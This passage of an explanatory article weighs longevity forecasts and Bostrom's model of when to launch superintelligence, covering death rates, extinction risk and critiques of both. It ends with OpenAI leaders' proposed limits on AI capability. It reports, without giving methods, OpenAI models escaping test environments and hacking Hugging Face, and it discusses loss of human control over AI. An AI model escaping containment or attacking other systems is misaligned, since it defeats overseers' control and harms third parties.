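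Partial reprogramming, which switches on a few genes, can undo several signs of age in a cell. This is better evidence for Musk's view because it suggests that ageing is partly reversible, but the treatment's effects vary too much between organs to show that ageing is "extremely solvable".

Diamandis sensibly advises people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030, but nearly everyone of working age will live that long. By the Gompertz law, a 60-year-old in November 2026 has about a 3% chance of dying before 2030. The difficulty is that medicine may have little to offer them by then. The first safety trial of Life Biosciences' eye treatment could run until 2031, and NewLimit's liver drug would still be in trials. A treatment that nobody has yet announced would have to reach patients before either of these.

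### Deadlines that have passed

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil predicted that American life expectancy would be rising by more than a year annually by the end of the decade. It rose by about two years over the whole decade. By 2024 he expected the same milestone in the early 2030s, about 20 years later than he had first predicted.

The technology Kurzweil was relying on did arrive, and its results count against his method more than one wrong date does. Reading a person's genome became thousands of times cheaper after 2001, but life expectancy hardly changed. The newer predictions assume that AI will be different, and it may be, but forecasters who expect better tools to lengthen lives now have at least one clear failure to explain.

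Some critics suspect that futurists predict breakthroughs for dates when they will still be alive to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed the pattern in colleagues' forecasts. Kurzweil, who is 78, fits it well, but Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found no sign of it in a large set of AI predictions they checked in 2012. The suspicion is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a forecast.

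In January 2025, Hassabis expected DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of that year, but it had none. Retro planned to begin human trials in 2025 and did. NewLimit is years ahead of its original schedule. Starting a trial depends largely on a company's own work and money, so these deadlines are easier to meet than deadlines for making people live longer.

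Companies with similar backing have failed in clinical trials. UNITY Biotechnology, funded by Bezos and the investor Peter Thiel, tried to treat age-related disease by clearing senescent cells. Its drug for arthritic knees did no better than a placebo in 2020, and the company laid off its remaining staff in 2025. Contrary Research lists several earlier waves of enthusiasm for anti-ageing treatments, each of which ended with disappointing clinical results.

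Aubrey de Grey used to say that the first person to live to 1,000 was probably already alive, a prediction that can't be confirmed for almost 900 years.

### The researchers who supposedly took up smoking

In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, said that many AI researchers were so sure AI would cure cancer that they had started smoking. He called this "kind of this mass psychosis social delusion".

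TechSpot repeats the story without a supporting name, number or survey, and there seems to be no public evidence that smoking has risen among AI researchers. A few real cases would not be surprising. If 3% of the staff at a 5,000-person laboratory smoked, roughly the rate among Americans with graduate degrees, it would have 150 smokers, and some of them might well joke that AI will save them. Supporting Sankar's "many" would require evidence that researchers who didn't smoke before had started because they expected AI to save them.

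Anyone who reasoned this way would be mistaken even if AI cured every cancer. Cancer accounts for only a little over a third of the deaths that smoking causes among American smokers, and heart and lung disease account for most of the rest. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life on average, as much as Retro hopes to add.

Believing in escape velocity should have the opposite effect, because a person who expects to live for centuries if they survive the next decade has far more to lose from a heart attack at 50. Diamandis's advice follows this logic. So Sankar's story, if true, would be evidence that people trust AI to cure cancer, not that they expect to live forever.

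### Objections from scientists of ageing

Specialists have objected to promises like these for two decades. In 2005, 28 researchers published a joint attack on de Grey's plan to reverse ageing by repairing several types of damage. They wrote that the idea of doing this within our lifetime "commands no respect at all within the informed scientific community", and objected that de Grey treated a list of unsolved problems as an engineering plan. Not all of them were pessimists about lifespan; they included Steven Austad, who had already made his bet with Olshansky.

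De Grey replied that people who study how ageing works are not necessarily the best judges of how to repair it. *Technology Review* then offered $20,000 to any scientist who could show that his plan was unworthy of serious debate. In 2006 the judges decided that nobody had earned the full prize. They found the plan unconvincing but did not think its critics had refuted it.

In 2016, researchers found that clearing senescent cells, one of de Grey's proposals, lengthened the lives of mice, so the 28 critics were too quick to dismiss at least that proposal. UNITY's treatment later failed in human knees, which supported the critics' warning about how much was still unknown.

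Kimmel, who has every reason to promote the field, told Fierce Biotech that research on ageing has suffered from "over-salesmanship" and too little rigorous science, and that many talented scientists stayed away to avoid being associated with it. If he is right, extravagant predictions may have slowed the research they were meant to encourage. They may also have helped to attract its current funding, including NewLimit's $435 million, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

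## Longer life as an argument about how fast to build AI

If AI would end most deaths, building it slowly means that more people die before it arrives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. But many researchers fear that the same technology could kill everyone, in which case building it too quickly would cause far more deaths. In the clip, Brockman doesn't use the possibility that death could become a choice to argue for building AI at any particular speed, though other people have.

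The most careful version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the idea that AI might endanger humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be best for everyone now alive. He concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

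### Bostrom's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between an operation that may kill them and refusing it, which is also fatal.

His simplest model allows only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

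$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

This is true for any risk below 97%.

The 97% depends on valuing a year in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom also considers, his formulas put the limit at 44%. He also allows for people who value extra years less the more they already have, and points out that few of us would flip a coin to either double our remaining lifespan or die immediately.

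In practice there are more options than now and never, and waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay, in years, is then

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If safety work removes a share *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

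Suppose an immediate launch would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it removes 90% a year, the best delay is only 20 months, because the risk falls so quickly. If it removes only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because more people would die of ordinary causes during the wait than the extra safety would save.

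The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. At a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year, more than 200 million people would die each year, over three times the actual number. Bostrom chose this rate because it gives the average person 40 more years, but most people alive are fairly young, and most of their risk lies decades ahead. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With an initial risk of 20% that shrinks by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months at Bostrom's rate but about ten years at the actual one, even accounting for people now alive getting older. This weakens his finding that the best delays are usually short.

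Bostrom's practical advice depends less on the death rate. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause there, usually for months or a few years, before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### A year's delay against one point of risk

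The world has about 8.3 billion people, so one extra percentage point of extinction risk means 83 million more expected deaths. If AI would stop nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year means 62 million more deaths. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than 62/83, or about 0.75, of a percentage point.

This slightly overstates how many deaths waiting would cause. About 6 million people a year would still die after a successful launch, and a launch that goes wrong saves nobody. If the risk is 10%, allowing for both lowers the break-even point to about 0.6 points.

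At that 10% risk, a year of safety work that cut the risk by a twentieth would lower it by only 0.5 percentage points, and the delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A cut of a tenth would lower it by a full point and make the delay worthwhile. Nobody can estimate the yearly progress of safety research precisely enough to know which case applies.

The answer also depends on age. A 30-year-old's chance of dying this year is about as low as Bostrom expects it to be after a successful launch, so waiting a year adds almost nothing to that person's chance of dying. An 80-year-old, with a 1 in 20 chance of dying within the year, should want to wait only if that lowers the risk of the launch by more than four percentage points. Bostrom makes the same point about the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. He argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off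 members should therefore launch sooner.

Other assumptions change the result far more:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of one more point of risk | Fall in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops ageing, and only people now alive count | 62 million deaths | 83 million deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI stops ageing, and people born in the next 1,000 years also count | 62 million deaths | 1.4 billion lives | 0.045 points |
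| AI cures cancer but people still age, and only people now alive count | 130 million years of life | 3.5 billion years of life | 0.04 points |

The second row assumes that births continue at today's 130 million a year and that preventing a life is as bad as ending one. If births continued for a million years instead of 1,000, lowering the risk by one part in two million would justify a year's delay. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be best on this view. Many philosophers reject the view, because someone who is never born doesn't miss anything.

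Even people who give weight to future generations shouldn't wait forever to launch AGI, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could end humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of launching. In the model, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also found it worrying that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles.

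The third row counts years of life, because a cancer patient saved by a cure gains about 13 years on average, not 1,400. About 10 million people die of cancer each year, so a year's delay means 130 million years of life lost. In Bostrom's now-or-never model, a cure for cancer alone would justify a risk of at most 6%. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

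Brockman's forecast of progress on diseases gives little reason to take large risks with AI, even if it is right. The possibility of making death a choice would be a much stronger reason, but only if doing so requires superintelligence.

### Objections to the argument

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarized Bostrom's paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom is more cautious, writing that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

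The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had also planned to analyze the best timing for minimizing extinction risk, but left it out because the text was already so long. He also told readers he would not argue that his standpoint is the correct one, or the one he would endorse overall. One defense of this standpoint is the fact that governments rarely give much weight to people who might be born thousands of years from now, but this doesn't show that they are right.

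Another objection is that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would favor waiting. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and some readers found this omission strange in a paper that models safety progress in four phases. He does say that weaker AI is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because clinical trials take time and new treatments spread slowly around the world.

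The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse the operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would choose for 8.3 billion people, including 30-year-olds who would gain by waiting.

Bostrom objects that during a pause, work might move to less cooperative countries or into the military, chips might keep improving and make the eventual advance more sudden, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when the leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends once a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

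### What Brockman has said about pace

Brockman has supported some restraint for years. In May 2023 he, Altman and Sutskever published a post on governing superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, they wanted the public to set limits on superintelligence democratically but thought it worth building despite the risks. They also suggested that developers could agree on how much AI capability should grow each year.

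In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, Brockman said in an interview, *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup* (Shontell, 2026), that OpenAI had taken one model down and added safeguards. He also said people underestimated how seriously it took safety. In September he told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment (making AI act as people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He said OpenAI was going step by step and that people must keep control of AI forever.

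His political spending suggests less enthusiasm for regulation. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) describes Brockman as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Opposing particular laws is consistent with wanting developers to slow down together, but the donations are a reason to ask whether he would accept government-enforced limits.

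On 30 November, less than four weeks after the interview in Napa, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

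Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They also disclosed that an AI agent had broken out of a test environment in September, and that OpenAI then temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". Bostrom finds this kind of pause the least dangerous. But their proposal commits OpenAI to very little so far, because it does not include a level for the first limit, a body to check that companies respect it, or a penalty for breaking it.

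A joint post is also imperfect evidence of Brockman's own views. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told the *New York Times* that both men thought handing control to AI was a "terrible idea" but disagreed about the risks and how to prevent it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Altman did not say which of them was more worried.

### Whether limits are compatible with ending ageing

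The proposal doesn't contradict Brockman's remark about death. He gave no date, so he can think death could become a choice and still want to move slowly.

In the post, Altman and Brockman distinguish superintelligence from the AI that companies are building now. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and write that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases. OpenAI had also listed new medicines among the benefits at stake when it called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

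Curing particular diseases may not require AI that exceeds the limits on superintelligence. The model that redesigned proteins for Retro, for example, was small and specialized. Those limits would probably have little effect on Brockman's 18-month forecast, since clinical trials are the slower step.

Ending ageing might require far more capable AI, or it might require better data and decades of trials with tools much like today's. If the weaker tools are enough, limits on superintelligence would cause few deaths, and the prospect of much longer lives would become an argument for patience, as Bostrom concedes. If only superintelligence can end ageing, each year of delay from the limits would cause about as many deaths as a year's delay in Bostrom's argument, and if superintelligence were never built, everyone now alive would eventually die. Brockman doesn't say in the clip which he expects.

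Altman and Brockman also reject any future in which people lose control, a concern that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, so a world in which AI ruled healthy people for 1,400 years could count as a success. He suggests that launching an AI could be worthwhile even if it were certain to be misaligned, since it might not kill everyone. Altman and Brockman warn that even perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

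Brockman does not argue in the clip that the possibility of making death a choice is a reason to build AI faster. Altman has come closer to making that argument. In October he told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Accepting "some harm" is far from accepting a risk of extinction, however, and the statement was Altman's alone. The two men's joint proposal does not specify how much risk of losing control would be too much, so their position cannot be compared with Bostrom's 97%.
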